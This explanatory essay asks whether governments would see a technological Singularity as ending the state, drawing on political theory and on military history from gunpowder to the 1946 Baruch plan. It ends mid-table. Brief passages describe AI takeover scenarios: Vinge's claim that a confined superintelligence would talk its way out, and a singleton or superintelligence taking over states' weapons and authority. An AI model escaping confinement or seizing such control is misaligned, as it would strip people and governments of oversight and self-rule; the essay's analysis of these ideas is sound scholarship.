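# Would a government or military regard a technological Singularity as the end of the state?

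## What the end of the state would mean, and why the Singularity might bring it

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines more intelligent than people drive change so fast that human affairs, including government, cannot continue as before. Some writers hold that a successful Singularity would leave governments and armed forces with nothing to do, and that officials would foresee this, regard it as the end of their state, and resist it (the end-of-state claim). Others answer that soldiers and statesmen would welcome a Singularity because it would end war (the end-of-war reply), or that states would try to build, buy or seize the technology because they expect to survive by controlling it (the ownership reply).

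The dispute mixes the question of whether the state would end with the question of whether the people who run it would think so and act on that belief. The answers can differ, since a government might come to an end without knowing it, or might fight a technology that it would have survived.

### Superintelligence and the Singularity

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Most writers now call this a superintelligence, meaning an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Good argued that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine would design better machines than people can, and those machines would design still better ones. He called this process an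 "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the event its usual name. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described a point where existing models fail and "a new reality rules", and expected it between 2005 and 2030. John von Neumann had spoken in the 1950s of accelerating progress approaching "some essential singularity", but Vinge thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the Singularity, and thought that without it people would get only a glut of technical riches. That intelligence could come from AI, but computer networks might also "wake up", biologists might improve the human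 brain, or people might become so closely linked to their computers that they counted as superhuman themselves. One early reader of the essay worried that this last path would create a sinister elite, and an elite of enhanced people could presumably run a state.

Vinge disagreed with Good's proviso. He argued that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, and that locking it up would fail because a mind thinking a million times faster than its jailers would eventually talk its way out. Much of the later argument about governments depends on this disagreement, because a state can own a docile superintelligence, but it is hard to see in what sense it could own one that is not docile.

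### What a state is, and what it is for

The standard definition of the state comes from the German sociologist Max Weber. In *Politics as a Vocation*, Weber (1919) defined a state as a community that successfully claims a "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" within a particular territory. Other bodies may use force only as far as the state permits. Weber defined the state by physical force, the means unique to political associations, rather than by its purposes, because such associations have at some time taken on nearly every task and no task has always been theirs alone.

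Weber's definition makes it harder to argue that AI would end the state by doing its work better. Under that definition, a state could hand over its schools, its statistics and most of its paperwork to machines and remain a state, provided it kept control of force. Weber wrote that the concept of the state would disappear if no social institution used violence, and that what remained would be "anarchy" in the specific sense of the word.

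In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave a reason for wanting a state, which Weber's definition does not. He argued that people who live without a common power to keep them in awe are at war, by which he meant the known readiness to fight as well as the fighting itself. Nobody farms, builds or trades when anyone may take the proceeds. Promises do not help, because nothing makes people keep them. So people give up their right to govern themselves to one man or one assembly, on condition that everyone else does the same, and in return they get peace at home and defence against foreigners.

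Hobbes also described what would make the bargain unnecessary. If a great multitude could be trusted to keep justice with no power over them, then so could all mankind, and there would be no need of government, "because there would be Peace without subjection". If a superintelligence stopped all violence because nobody dared to cross it, people would have peace by subjection, and in Hobbes's terms they would have acquired a new sovereign. A Singularity would make government as such pointless only if it changed people, or their circumstances, so thoroughly that they kept the peace without being forced.

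### War and the making of states

In Hobbes's account, the state exists mainly to prevent violence at home. He compared kings to gladiators facing each other with weapons drawn, but thought this did their subjects little harm because it kept their industry going. An end to war between nations would therefore remove the state's job of defending against foreign enemies but leave its job of keeping peace at home. Two twentieth-century writers tied the state much more closely to foreign war, and in their accounts the end of war begins to look like the end of the state.

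In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, the American sociologist Charles Tilly (1985) argued that "war makes states" and traced the process through several centuries of European history. A lord who wanted to beat his rivals needed men, arms, food and money, and took them from the population he controlled. To take them regularly, he needed tax collectors, courts and account keepers, and he had to disarm or buy off the local magnates who might have taken them instead. Armies also needed supply services and a bureaucracy to run them. National states grew out of this effort to fight, though nobody involved had set out to build one. Before the twentieth century, a state that neglected war was likely to disappear.

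Tilly compared state making to a protection racket, in which the same party creates the danger and charges for protection from it. He said he offered few illustrations of the argument and "no evidence worthy of the name". The argument is also about how states began, and what built an institution need not be what keeps it going. Some of Tilly's own material suggests this, since taxes and spending rose sharply in wartime and did not fall back to their old level when peace came. A permanent peace might eventually end the institutions that war created, but nothing in the European record shows this happening.

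For Carl Schmitt, a German professor of constitutional law, the state depended by definition on the possibility of war. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt*, he published the first version of *The Concept of the Political* in 1927, defending the view that all true politics rests on the distinction between friend and enemy. By an enemy he meant a public one, another organised people whom one's own people might have to fight. He held that the state is the body that decides who the enemy is and can ask its members to die and to kill because of that decision, though he did not praise war or think it had to be frequent. If war became impossible everywhere, there would be no enemy to decide on, and so no politics and no states, although there might still be commerce, art, law and plenty of intrigue. Even a world government would be a state only in a loose sense,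 and its citizens would have about as much in common politically as the passengers on a bus.

If Schmitt is right, anyone who promises officials a world where war is impossible is also promising them a world without their states. That doesn't follow on Weber's view, because a government could police its territory forever without a foreign enemy. Schmitt's argument persuades only those who already accept that enmity is what makes a body political, and most people would still call a peaceful country with a government and a police force a state.

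Schmitt also asked who in a pacified world would hold the frightening power that a worldwide economic and technical organisation implies, and this question has lasted better than his definition. He dismissed the idea that things would administer themselves.

### Costa Rica, a state without an army

Costa Rica can be used to test these theories. On 1 December 1948 José Figueres, head of the junta that had won a short civil war there, abolished the army and tore down a wall of the Bellavista Barracks to mark the occasion. Article 12 of the 1949 constitution, reproduced in *Costa Rica's Constitutional Abolition*, abolishes the army "as a permanent institution" and provides for the necessary police. The country still has only a civil guard, according to the Tico Times' *No Army in Costa Rica* (2025).

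In Americas Quarterly's *Why Did Costa Rica Really Abolish Its Military?*, the political scientist Cristina Eguizábal argues that Figueres took advantage of the army's weakness to remove it as a potential political rival. Civilian governments had been cutting its budget since a military dictator fell in 1919. Figueres disbanded both the army he had defeated and his own troops so that neither could threaten later civilian governments, and the military budget went to schools and health care.

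By Weber's test, the Costa Rican state came out of this intact and perhaps stronger, since one fewer armed body inside its borders could dispute its authority. The case is less clear by Tilly's account, because Costa Rica still needed defence. It got some from the Rio Treaty of 1947, a mutual security pact for the Americas, and from the Organization of American States, which mediated between Costa Rica and Nicaragua in 1949, in 1955 and again in the 1980s. It also kept some defence of its own. When exiles backed by the Nicaraguan dictator Anastasio Somoza attacked in 1955, the civil guard drove them off, as The Tico Times recounts, and Eguizábal notes that Congress may still raise a temporary force in an emergency. Tilly had noticed that twentieth-century states could survive without much war making of their own if another state supplied the means, and Costa Rica's treaties look like a similar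 arrangement.

Schmitt would have said that Costa Rica had lost its independence, because he thought a people that relies on a protector lets the protector choose its enemies and so falls under the protector's rule. But Costa Rica has elected its own presidents and run its own police for more than seventy years, which is hard to reconcile with his view. Its example shows that a state can survive without a military while other states keep theirs, but nobody has yet seen what happens to states when none of them has one.

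### Four ways for a state to end

"The end of the state" may mean any of four things, and officials would have different reasons to fear each.

The mildest possibility is that the state becomes redundant because AI systems settle disputes, relieve poverty and prevent crime so well that nobody needs the government's services. On Weber's definition, this alone would not end the state. It could keep its police and go on collecting taxes for as long as people obeyed, although they would have a continuing reason to question the taxes.

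A state can also lose its monopoly on force while its services run as before. Perhaps a company or an AI system inside the territory becomes able to use force without permission, and the government cannot stop it. Weber traced the modern state to princes who took the means of war and administration away from private holders, until no official owned the weapons or the money he controlled. That process would be reversed if someone else's software controlled the government's weapons. Citizens might then shift their allegiance, since Hobbes wrote that subjects are obliged to obey the sovereign only as long as he can protect them, and after that they turn to whoever can.

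The third possibility is that states are absorbed into what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic would qualify, as would a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. It might leave a great variety of independent bodies in place and enforce only a few background conditions, almost unnoticed. National governments could then keep their flags, parliaments and tax offices without having the final say over any of them. Whether that counts as the end of those states is partly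 a matter of definition, but their governments would probably notice the loss of authority.

Lastly, one state may end another by getting to superintelligence first. The winner would survive, and so would the state as an institution. Bostrom counts a decisive technological lead among the more likely routes to a singleton, because the leader could use its advantage to stop anyone from catching up. In that case, the losing states would be absorbed as well as defeated, and the winning government would become the agency at the top. Of the four endings, only this one gives officials a reason to speed up the research, whereas a fear of becoming redundant would be a reason to ban it.

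### The end-of-state claim, step by step

Set out in full, the claim runs as follows:

1. Singularity research succeeds.
2. What it produces replaces government and defence.
3. Officials foresee this.
4. Officials value the survival of their institution above whatever would replace it.
5. Therefore officials resist the research.

Premises 1 and 2 are about what would happen to the state, while 3 and 4 are about what officials believe and want. The conclusion could hold even if the first two were false, because officials who wrongly believed that a Singularity would replace them would still resist it. Proof that the state would survive therefore could not settle how governments will behave.

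People who give the end-of-war reply reject premise 4. They can accept that the state would visibly disappear and still expect a general who has seen war to think peace worth the loss. Theorists of the state give them little support. Weber thought that officials are ultimately bound to a ruler by fear of losing their pay and honour. Tilly borrowed a sharper version of this argument from the economic historian Frederic Lane. If a prince can keep order and hold off enemies for 50 million pounds but collects 75 million in taxes, the remaining 25 million is tribute. Citizens who really owned the government would want its managers to keep both costs and tribute low, whereas managers who owned it would keep costs high because those include their own wages. On this reasoning, a machine that supplied protection for almost nothing would please the citizens and alarm the managers, so premise 4 would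 be most likely to hold in a military junta and least likely in a working democracy. But the model considers only incentives and leaves out the possibility that officials mean what they say about peace.

Costa Rica is also relevant to this premise because it shows that governments and militaries can have different interests. Figueres gladly gave up the army, including his own forces, because he could do so without giving up the government. The army he had defeated could not oppose him.

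The ownership reply is that premise 2 is false, because a superintelligence in government hands would replace clerks and soldiers but leave the government in place, better armed than before. This reply works only if the superintelligence is something like Good's docile machine. If Vinge was right that such a mind cannot be anyone's tool, a state that built one would bring about the outcome it hoped to avoid. And if the first state to build one gains a decisive lead, ownership saves only that state's government, and the others have as much to fear as the end-of-state claim implies. Those governments might then resist their rivals' research while continuing their own. A later proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), would use the threat of sabotaging rivals' projects as a form of deterrence.

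A further reply, aimed at premise 3, is that officials would notice too late. Vinge expected the runaway to be faster than any earlier technical revolution. He also expected the event that set it off to be a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers, who would think they were just tweaking some parameters. But he expected warning signs too, as machines took over higher and higher levels of work and the idea of the Singularity spread until it was commonplace. Even if the event itself surprised officials, they could have seen for years roughly what was coming, and that may be enough for them to start resisting.

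Even if all four premises are granted, 5 does not automatically follow. Officials who fear a Singularity must also believe that resisting it would work, and Vinge thought that government fear would not stop it. A country that halts its own research gains nothing if another continues, so a frightened government has reason to stop only if it expects the others to stop too. Bostrom lists avoiding dangerous arms races among the problems that may be unsolvable while the world contains many independent powers. If he is right, governments that wanted to save themselves by halting together might need a singleton to coordinate them.

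## Before 1945: inventions that were expected to end war or ruin armies

### Gunpowder and the size of states

Gunpowder ruined many small governments, along with armies built around knights. A high stone wall had let a minor lord defy a king for months, but by the late fifteenth century siege cannon could knock it down in days. A foot soldier with a few weeks' drill could shoot a knight who had needed years of training and several costly horses. Engineers eventually designed low, thick, angled walls that could hold out against cannon, but both the walls and the guns were very expensive, and rulers with large treasuries could afford them more easily.

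Over the same centuries Europe's states became far fewer. Tilly, who argued that war made states, counted about 500 more or less independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. The earlier figure depends heavily on what counts as a state. Merchants and Mechanics' *The Emergence of European States* (2018) gives between 80 and 500 for 1490, typically with about 300,000 people each, and about 30 for 1890. It attributes the change to new kinds of military force and the need to pay for them. The geography of wealth probably mattered too, since small independent states tended to form where towns grew.

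Gunpowder therefore helped to destroy hundreds of states, but the state survived as an institution. It even brought kingdoms closer to Weber's definition of a state, because a king with cannon could take the castles from which local lords had used force independently. Most of the rulers who stood to lose bought cannon themselves, and refusing would not have kept the guns from their neighbours.

### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

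Japan is the usual example of a country that did give up a weapon. Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, argued in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that the Japanese abandoned firearms for more than two centuries. According to the summary in Kirkus Reviews (1979), the gun had beaten the sword in Japan by 1575 and Japanese weapons were arguably ahead of Europe's, but after 1637 the country abandoned guns until American warships arrived. In a passage that the Nippon Foundation quotes, Perrin wrote that he thought this should be a model for controlling nuclear weapons. The reviewer in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine (*a giant step back*, 1979) liked the story but doubted that an oddity from a closed feudal country, during a long peace, proved that people can control technology.

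Japanese historians have a more basic objection, that Japan never gave up the gun. Enomoto (2018) sets out their findings in *Giving Up the Gun?*. An order of 1588 told villagers to surrender all weapons, including guns, but officials enforced it mainly against the wearing of swords, which marked a man as a warrior. In 1687, villagers in the Matsumoto domain had more than 1,000 guns, while the domain's warriors had 200. After a rebellion in 1637 and 1638, the lord of Karatsu took 324 firearms from the surviving rebels, and in 1639 the new lord gave them back. Villagers needed them to shoot boar and deer. The warriors kept their guns too, and according to Galindo García (2026) in *Tools and regalia*, they turned shooting into a martial art with its own schools and secret scrolls.

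Perrin's account holds up better for the making of guns. From 1607 the shogunate, the military government of the Tokugawa family, tried to confine gun-making to the town of Nagahama. It later paid the smiths there whether or not they made guns, so that they would have no reason to sell elsewhere. Galindo García reports that in Sakai, another gun-making town, output fell from 3,883 guns in 1653 to about 500 by the end of the century. In *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, lupusyonderboy (2021) partly defends Perrin by quoting Alexander Astroth, who argues that the shogunate stopped manufacture and innovation on purpose and that peace alone would not have done it. The controls could be evaded, however. MLIT, the Japanese ministry for land and transport, describes how the lord of Sendai secretly sent craftsmen to learn the trade and then set up a hidden gun works.

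So the shogunate held back a military technology for about two centuries, which is less than Perrin claimed but still unusual. It had beaten its rivals at home and faced no serious enemy abroad, and the policy made its position safer. It did this without disarming the villagers. An ordinance of 1610 threatened to wipe out any village that used bows, spears or guns in a quarrel over land or water, and villages that owned hundreds of weapons kept the peace for fear of it. A government can apparently hold Weber's monopoly on the legitimate use of force even where farmers own more guns than soldiers do.

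The arrangement lasted until foreigners came with better weapons. By then the shogunate was too weak to rearm on its own and had to let the domains rearm, and in 1868 some of them overthrew it.

### Gatling's gun and Bloch's impossible war

The American inventor Richard Gatling patented a hand-cranked rapid-fire gun in 1862. In an 1877 letter, he wrote that he had watched soldiers leave for the Civil War and come back wounded, sick or dead. He had thought that a gun that let one man do the work of a hundred would largely remove the need for big armies, so far fewer men would be exposed to battle and disease.

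Gatling assumed that a government has a fixed amount of fighting to do and will need fewer soldiers if each can do more of it. But the amount depends on the enemy, who can buy the same gun. Governments gave their soldiers machine guns without cutting their numbers, and between 1914 and 1918 they mobilized tens of millions of people.

Ivan Bloch thought that new weapons would stop war by making it unbearable. Bloch was a Polish banker who had financed railways for the Russian Empire, and in 1898 he published six volumes in Russian on what a war between the great powers would now be like. The journalist W. T. Stead published the last volume in English as *Is War Now Impossible?* In his preface to Bloch's *Modern weapons and modern war* (1900), Stead wrote that "The Future of War" was the wrong title because Bloch's thesis was that there would be no future war. Bloch thought that colonial campaigns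 would go on and that a great power could still start a war with another, but that it would be committing suicide.

Bloch begins his argument in *The Future of War in Its Technical Economic and Political Relations* with the rifle. Magazine rifles fired much faster than the single-shot weapons of the Franco-Prussian War of 1870, smokeless powder hid the shooter, and smaller cartridges let him carry more ammunition. Bloch estimated that the rifle then in service was five times as deadly as the French chassepot of 1870 and that the next one would be forty times as effective. The Spectator, reviewing the book in November 1899, saw no reason to doubt these figures. Artillery had improved even more. In an exchange with Stead that Isegoria reprints, Bloch said that French guns were at least 116 times as deadly as the batteries of 1870. These multiples look too precise, since they are based on what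 a weapon can do and frightened men shoot badly, but Bloch was right that weapons were becoming deadlier.

Bloch then argued that the improvement favoured the defender, because a man in a trench shows little of himself while his attacker has to cross open ground. According to *The Great War* (2016), his message was that defenders in deep trenches, with barbed wire, machine guns and rapid-fire cannon, would always have the advantage. Attacks would fail, and neither army would be able to reach the other.

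The rest of Bloch's argument is economic. With no decisive battle to end the war, each government would have to keep millions of men in the field, while farms and factories produced less without them and foreign trade dried up. Spending would rise as the means to pay for it shrank. The war would be "not fighting, but famine", and it would end in bankruptcy and the break-up of society. According to Sapper's *Overcoming War* (2008), Bloch expected revolution in Russia in particular.

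Bloch's book therefore resembles the later end-of-state claim. He told rulers that a change in technology threatened their states, and he relied on their wish to survive. But he wanted them to give up war, whereas under the end-of-state claim officials would try to stop the technology.

### The Hague Conference and the British officers

In August 1898 Tsar Nicholas II called for an international conference on limiting armaments, which met at The Hague the following May. Sapper credits Bloch with giving impetus to the conference. The Russian government also had a financial motive, since Austria-Hungary was planning to buy quick-firing field guns that Russia could not easily afford to match.

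The delegates turned down the main Russian proposal, a freeze on the size of armies and military budgets, and recorded only that limiting such spending was highly desirable. They did draw up three bans:

- dropping projectiles and explosives from balloons, for five years;
- shells whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas;
- bullets that expand or flatten in the body.

Even these bans met opposition. Britain, which had used expanding bullets in colonial wars, rejected the ban on them, and the American naval delegate, Alfred Thayer Mahan, opposed the ban on gas shells. The conference also agreed on laws of land warfare and set up a Permanent Court of Arbitration, which governments could choose to use. Governments mostly gave up weapons they did not yet have or thought they could do without. They placed no limits on magazine rifles, quick-firing artillery or machine guns, the weapons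 on which Bloch had based his argument.

In the summer of 1901 Bloch presented his case to British officers in lectures at the Royal United Service Institution in London. Britain was then at war with the Boers of South Africa, whose riflemen had repelled several frontal attacks from their trenches, and Bloch cited this as proof. According to the historian T. H. E. Travers in *Technology, Tactics, and Morale* (1979), the officers could hardly deny that rifle fire had become deadlier. Their main answer was that Bloch neglected morale, and that disciplined troops with the will to attack could still get through. They also thought South Africa was a poor guide to a war in Europe.

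The officers who rejected Bloch's argument had some grounds for doing so. The British had beaten the main Boer armies once they had enough men to go round the trenches instead of straight at them. In France, though, there would be no way round. The officers argued about tactics, and although their training to attack may partly explain why they rejected Bloch, there is no need to assume that they secretly feared for their jobs.

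### Bloch's forecast and the First World War

The fighting went much as Bloch had said it would. By the end of 1914 trenches ran from the North Sea to Switzerland, and for more than three years attacks on them gained little ground and caused enormous casualties. In 1915 the Oxford zoologist Edward Poulton recalled Bloch in a lecture, *Science and the Great War*, and suggested that military experts might be wrong to expect fighting to decide the war, since economic and financial pressure might have to decide it instead. Hunger and exhaustion helped to break Russia, Austria-Hungary and Germany, although the fighting in 1918 was also decisive, which Bloch had thought it could not be.

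Bloch was wrong that the prospect would deter anyone. Some of the people who planned the war agreed with him about the economics. Alfred von Schlieffen, a former chief of the German general staff, wrote in 1909 that long wars had become impossible for nations that lived by trade and industry. Bloch had concluded from this that governments must not fight, but Schlieffen thought it meant they must win quickly. German planners accordingly counted on defeating France in about six weeks, a plan that increased the danger both men had correctly seen.

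Bloch also underestimated the state. The British and French governments conscripted, rationed and borrowed on a scale that few people had thought possible, and they had larger bureaucracies after the war than before it. The Russian, German, Austro-Hungarian and Ottoman empires fell, but other states took over their territory, so Europe ended up with more states than it had before the war.

This history weakens the premise that officials will foresee a threat to their states and act on it. Bloch warned them sixteen years ahead, in several languages and with figures, and explained his warning in person to professional soldiers. His readers could still find a respectable military reason to expect the next war to be short.

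### Gunners and cavalrymen

Officers can be much quicker to notice a threat to their own ship or regiment. The historian Elting Morison (1950) studied a case in which the US Navy resisted a better way of aiming its guns. Before 1898 a gunner estimated the range, fixed the barrel at the right elevation and waited for the roll of the ship to bring his sights onto the target. He had to decide to fire slightly early to allow for his reaction time. In 1898 a British captain, Percy Scott, noticed that one of his men shot better than the others because he unconsciously worked the elevating gear back and forth against the roll. Scott changed the gear ratio so that every gunner could do this, and mounted the telescopic sight so that the recoil no longer drove it into the gunner's eye. Gunners could then keep their guns on the target all the time.

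In 1899 five American ships each fired for five minutes at an old lightship 1,600 yards away. They hit its sails twice. Six years later, after the navy had adopted continuous-aim firing, one gunner made 15 hits in one minute at the same range on a target 75 feet by 25. Half of them fell inside a bull's eye 50 inches square.

William Sims, a junior American officer who had learned the method from Scott, sent 13 official reports on it to Washington. At first nobody answered, and cockroaches ate parts of the reports in the files. When Sims began circulating copies to other officers, the Bureau of Ordnance replied that continuous-aim firing was impossible, because five men working the gear could not move a gun fast enough to keep up with the ship's roll. The bureau had tested this at the Washington Navy Yard on solid ground, where the men had no ship's motion to help them. Officials then called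 Sims a crackbrained egotist and a falsifier of evidence. He finally wrote to President Theodore Roosevelt, who brought him home in 1902 and put him in charge of target practice.

Some of the opposition was personal, since Sims was criticising equipment that the bureau's own men had designed. The navy had also just won the Spanish-American War with the old method, even though only 121 of its 9,500 shots had hit. But Morison thought the main reason was that military organizations are "societies built around and upon the prevailing weapon systems", whose members sense correctly that a new weapon will rearrange the society. Better gunnery later changed ship design, fleet tactics and promotion, and the gunnery officer, whom nobody had taken very seriously, became one of the most powerful men on board.

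Morison's proposed remedy is relevant to the end-of-war reply. He thought people resist change less when they identify with an organisation's purpose than with its tools or way of life. A general who cares most about keeping the country safe could perhaps accept a machine that did this without generals. Morison's own case gives little reason to expect this, since everyone in it was supposed to care about national defence, yet most defended the existing equipment.

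Horse cavalry lasted much longer. In *The Horse Cavalry in the Twentieth Century* (1958), Edward Katzenbach traced its survival through the arrival of the magazine rifle, the machine gun and the tank. The British cavalry manual of 1907 still said that the rifle could not replace "the magnetism of the charge, and the terror of cold steel". Erskine Childers argued in *War and the Arme Blanche* (1910) that the great collision of horsemen on which cavalry theory depended practically never happened. In the United States, the last chief of cavalry was still defending the horse when the army abolished his office in 1942. Part of Katzenbach's explanation is that armies have no regular test of whether their methods work, as a firm does when an obsolete product loses money every year. A cavalry regiment can go decades without meeting a serious enemy.

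The common portrayal of cavalrymen as stupid is unfair in places. Badsey (2007) argues that it comes from a partisan reading of the Boer War. After that war, the British cavalry replaced its carbines with a longer-range rifle and adopted tactics for fighting on foot. Badsey disputes the usual view that outsiders forced these reforms on it. Many cavalry regiments later switched to tanks and armoured cars and kept their names, so a branch may survive the loss of its main weapon by adopting the replacement.

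Sims and the cavalry officers were arguing about a threat to one branch of the armed forces, or to its way of life, so their quarrels are weak evidence that soldiers would resist a Singularity on behalf of the state. In the American naval case, the head of state sided with Sims because a navy that could hit its targets made the country stronger. If a machine threatened the armed forces as a whole, for example by making large armies unnecessary, as Gatling hoped, generals might oppose it while the government welcomed the savings. Figueres's government in Costa Rica later had a similar interest when it abolished the army.

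William Sims wrote to President Roosevelt when the navy resisted his reforms, but there is no higher official to write to when the threat is to the state itself. Governments accepted new weapons because they feared other governments, and the weak ones felt this pressure most. Europe's small princes bought cannon even though they had the most to fear from them. The shogunate could go without better guns until 1853 because until then it had no rival that had them.

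## 1945 to 1968: the atomic bomb and the claim that the nation-state was finished

### Norman Cousins and *One World or None*

The atomic bomb persuaded many serious people that the nation-state had to end. On 18 August 1945, nine days after the destruction of Nagasaki, the American magazine editor Norman Cousins published *Modern Man Is Obsolete*, an editorial in which he called national sovereignty "the greatest obsolescence of all" and a preposterous holdover from tribal instinct (Cousins, 1945). The blog Arms Control Wonk (2017) still recommends the editorial to anyone entering the field.

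Cousins argued that no power in history had ever kept a new weapon to itself, so the Americans, British and Canadians would not keep the bomb to themselves, and trying to would only spur other countries on. Once many countries had it, he thought, their ordinary competition would sooner or later lead to a war that might kill everyone. Only a world government could police atomic energy everywhere. Cousins told readers they could discard the economic and humanitarian arguments for world government, because this one was enough. He wanted that government to be a federation, according to the National WWII Museum's *From Hiroshima to Human Extinction*.

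Cousins used "obsolete" to mean that sovereignty had become too dangerous to keep, not to predict that it would fade away by itself. He thought people would give it up once they feared for their lives, so he wanted the public constantly reminded of the danger. Cousins asked frightened rulers to give up the final say over their own countries, while Bloch had asked them only to give up war.

Scientists who had worked on the bomb made a similar case in *One World or None*, a book that the Federation of American Scientists published in March 1946. Albert Einstein wrote in it that a supranational organisation should have sole control of military power. According to Time's review, *World War III Preview*, none of the contributors believed there was an effective defence against atomic bombs delivered by aircraft or rocket.

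One of those contributors, General Henry Arnold, had commanded the US Army Air Forces during the war. He calculated that with atomic bombs his B-29s could have done all their damage to Japan in a single day, using bombs that cost $200 million. He wrote that destruction by air power had become "too cheap and easy", and that civilisation now depended on the good sense of the men who controlled it. But in November 1945 he had told the secretary of war that, for the foreseeable future, security against the bomb would rest on the ability to attack at once with overwhelming force. He seems to have held both views, the first as a hope for the world and the second as advice to his own government, which took that advice.

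Deudney (2024), in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, estimates that one-world thinking dominated the nuclear debate from about 1945 to 1960. This can only describe the debate among thinkers, since he also finds that nuclear-armed governments mostly listened to people who regarded the bomb as one more weapon. He notes that the one-world idea flourished before anyone had built bombs in large numbers and before the hydrogen bomb existed. Its supporters expected a nuclear war soon unless the world was reorganised. When no war came, they lost much of their audience, although the weapons were by then far more dangerous.

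### John Herz and the hard shell of the state

The political scientist John Herz stated the claim most carefully. In *Rise and Demise of the Territorial State* (1957), he wrote that the meaning and function of the sovereign nation-state "have become doubtful". Like Hobbes, he tied obedience to protection, and he argued that a change in weapons can change who can provide that protection. The lord of a castle could provide it until gunpowder came into use. The poet Ariosto cursed the new weapon in defence of chivalry, and Herz quoted his lines because they reminded him of the despair of his own day.

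After the age of the castle, protection required a larger territory with fortresses and an army around its edge. Stirk's *John H. Herz* (2005) explains that Herz called this edge the state's "hard shell". Herz borrowed the philosopher Leibniz's idea that a sovereign is someone who can constrain his subjects and whom no superior power can constrain. A sovereign in this sense needs a country large enough to defend. The League of Nations still applied something like this test in the 1920s, when it refused Liechtenstein membership.

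Herz argued that blockade, propaganda and bombers had already weakened the state's protective shell before 1945, and that nuclear weapons bypassed it. He cites a letter by Benjamin Franklin, who had watched a balloon rise over Paris in 1783. Franklin wrote that the invention might convince sovereigns of the folly of wars, because no prince could guard his dominions against ten thousand men descending from the clouds. If even the strongest government could no longer shield its territory, it could not provide the protection for which people had accepted it.

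Herz doubted that a government could give its people stable protection by threatening to retaliate. Each side has to guess whether the other will behave rationally, then what the other guesses about its own rationality, and so on, until no sane calculation is possible. Later scholars were more confident. Stirk quotes Robert Jervis, who thought that nuclear weapons had the same effect as a military advantage for the defender. A country that can destroy its attacker is very hard to conquer, even if it cannot stop a single incoming bomb. A state's own nuclear arsenal may therefore serve as a new shell, but only as long as everybody believes the threat to retaliate.

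### The offer to put the atom under international control

In 1946 the American government proposed something like what Cousins wanted, but only for the atomic energy industry. The first version appeared in March and was named after Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power agency. Its drafters, who included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, did not trust inspection alone. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so inspectors would have had to judge the intentions of governments that were entitled to run such plants.

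*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (text from Atomic Archive) proposed international ownership instead. An Atomic Development Authority would own or lease uranium and thorium wherever they occurred in useful quantities. It would also build and run the production plants and do all research on atomic explosives. Nations would keep other research and the safer kinds of power reactor, under licence. This would make inspection much easier, because anyone else who mined uranium would be breaking the rules, whatever their purpose.

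Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. He told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). His plan kept the authority and its inspectors and added punishments for violations. According to Time's 1946 news report *Faces to the Sun*, violations would count as international crimes and bring "condign punishments", and no great power could use its Security Council veto to escape them. The United States would give up its lead in stages as other countries accepted the controls. Delegates received the speech warmly but privately told each other that the veto clause was unrealistic.

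The Soviet government had several reasons to refuse. It would have had to admit foreign surveyors and inspectors early on, while the Americans kept their bombs until a late stage. Most members of the United Nations then sided with Washington, so without a veto the Soviet Union could expect to lose any vote on whether to punish it. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order on 19 June. Every country would first ban the bomb and destroy its stocks within three months, though only the United States had any, and controls would come later. The Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* indicate that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely without necessarily thinking an agreement possible or even desirable. They also had their own bomb project, which succeeded in August 1949.

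Neither side changed its position in the six months after the speech, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The United States would not surrender its bombs without controls, because its army was going home while Soviet troops remained in eastern Europe. At the end of December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent and had failed by early 1947.

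The arrangement would have left both governments with their police, taxes and ordinary armies, so they would have remained states by Weber's test. They still refused to take the risk, although both said in public that the alternative might be catastrophe. This somewhat supports the premise that officials put their state's independence above a safer arrangement that would limit it. It does not support the idea that they would resist the research, since both governments were pursuing it as fast as they could.

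### The Atomic Energy Act and the stockpile

While Baruch negotiated, Congress put atomic energy at home almost entirely under state ownership. The Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed on 1 August 1946, created an Atomic Energy Commission of five civilians to take over the wartime laboratories and factories. The commission became the only lawful owner of fissionable material in the country and, with small exceptions for research, of the plants that made it. Nobody could hold a patent on an atomic weapon. Information about making bombs or fissionable material was "restricted data", secret by default until the commission released it, and a court could impose the death penalty on someone who passed it on in order to injure the United States.

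The War Department had backed an earlier bill that would have let serving officers sit on the commission, but many of the scientists lobbied against it. The Act let officers only advise the commissioners, and it kept the bombs under civilian control unless the president ordered otherwise. American politicians evidently worried that they might lose control of a new source of force to their own military.

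The Act also cut off the British, who had helped to build the bomb. In October 1946 Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, came from a bruising talk with the American secretary of state and told colleagues that Britain must have its own bomb, whatever it cost. An official who was present remembered him wanting "the bloody Union Jack on top of it". The following January, a few ministers secretly decided to build one. Cousins had predicted that an attempt at monopoly would have this effect, but he had expected the danger to make sovereignty unattractive. Bevin concluded that a country would be less sovereign without a bomb.

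The United States had very few bombs in the years when people were calling the state obsolete. Figures that the American government later declassified show how quickly that changed:

| Year | Warheads in the US stockpile |
|---|---|
| 1946 | 9 |
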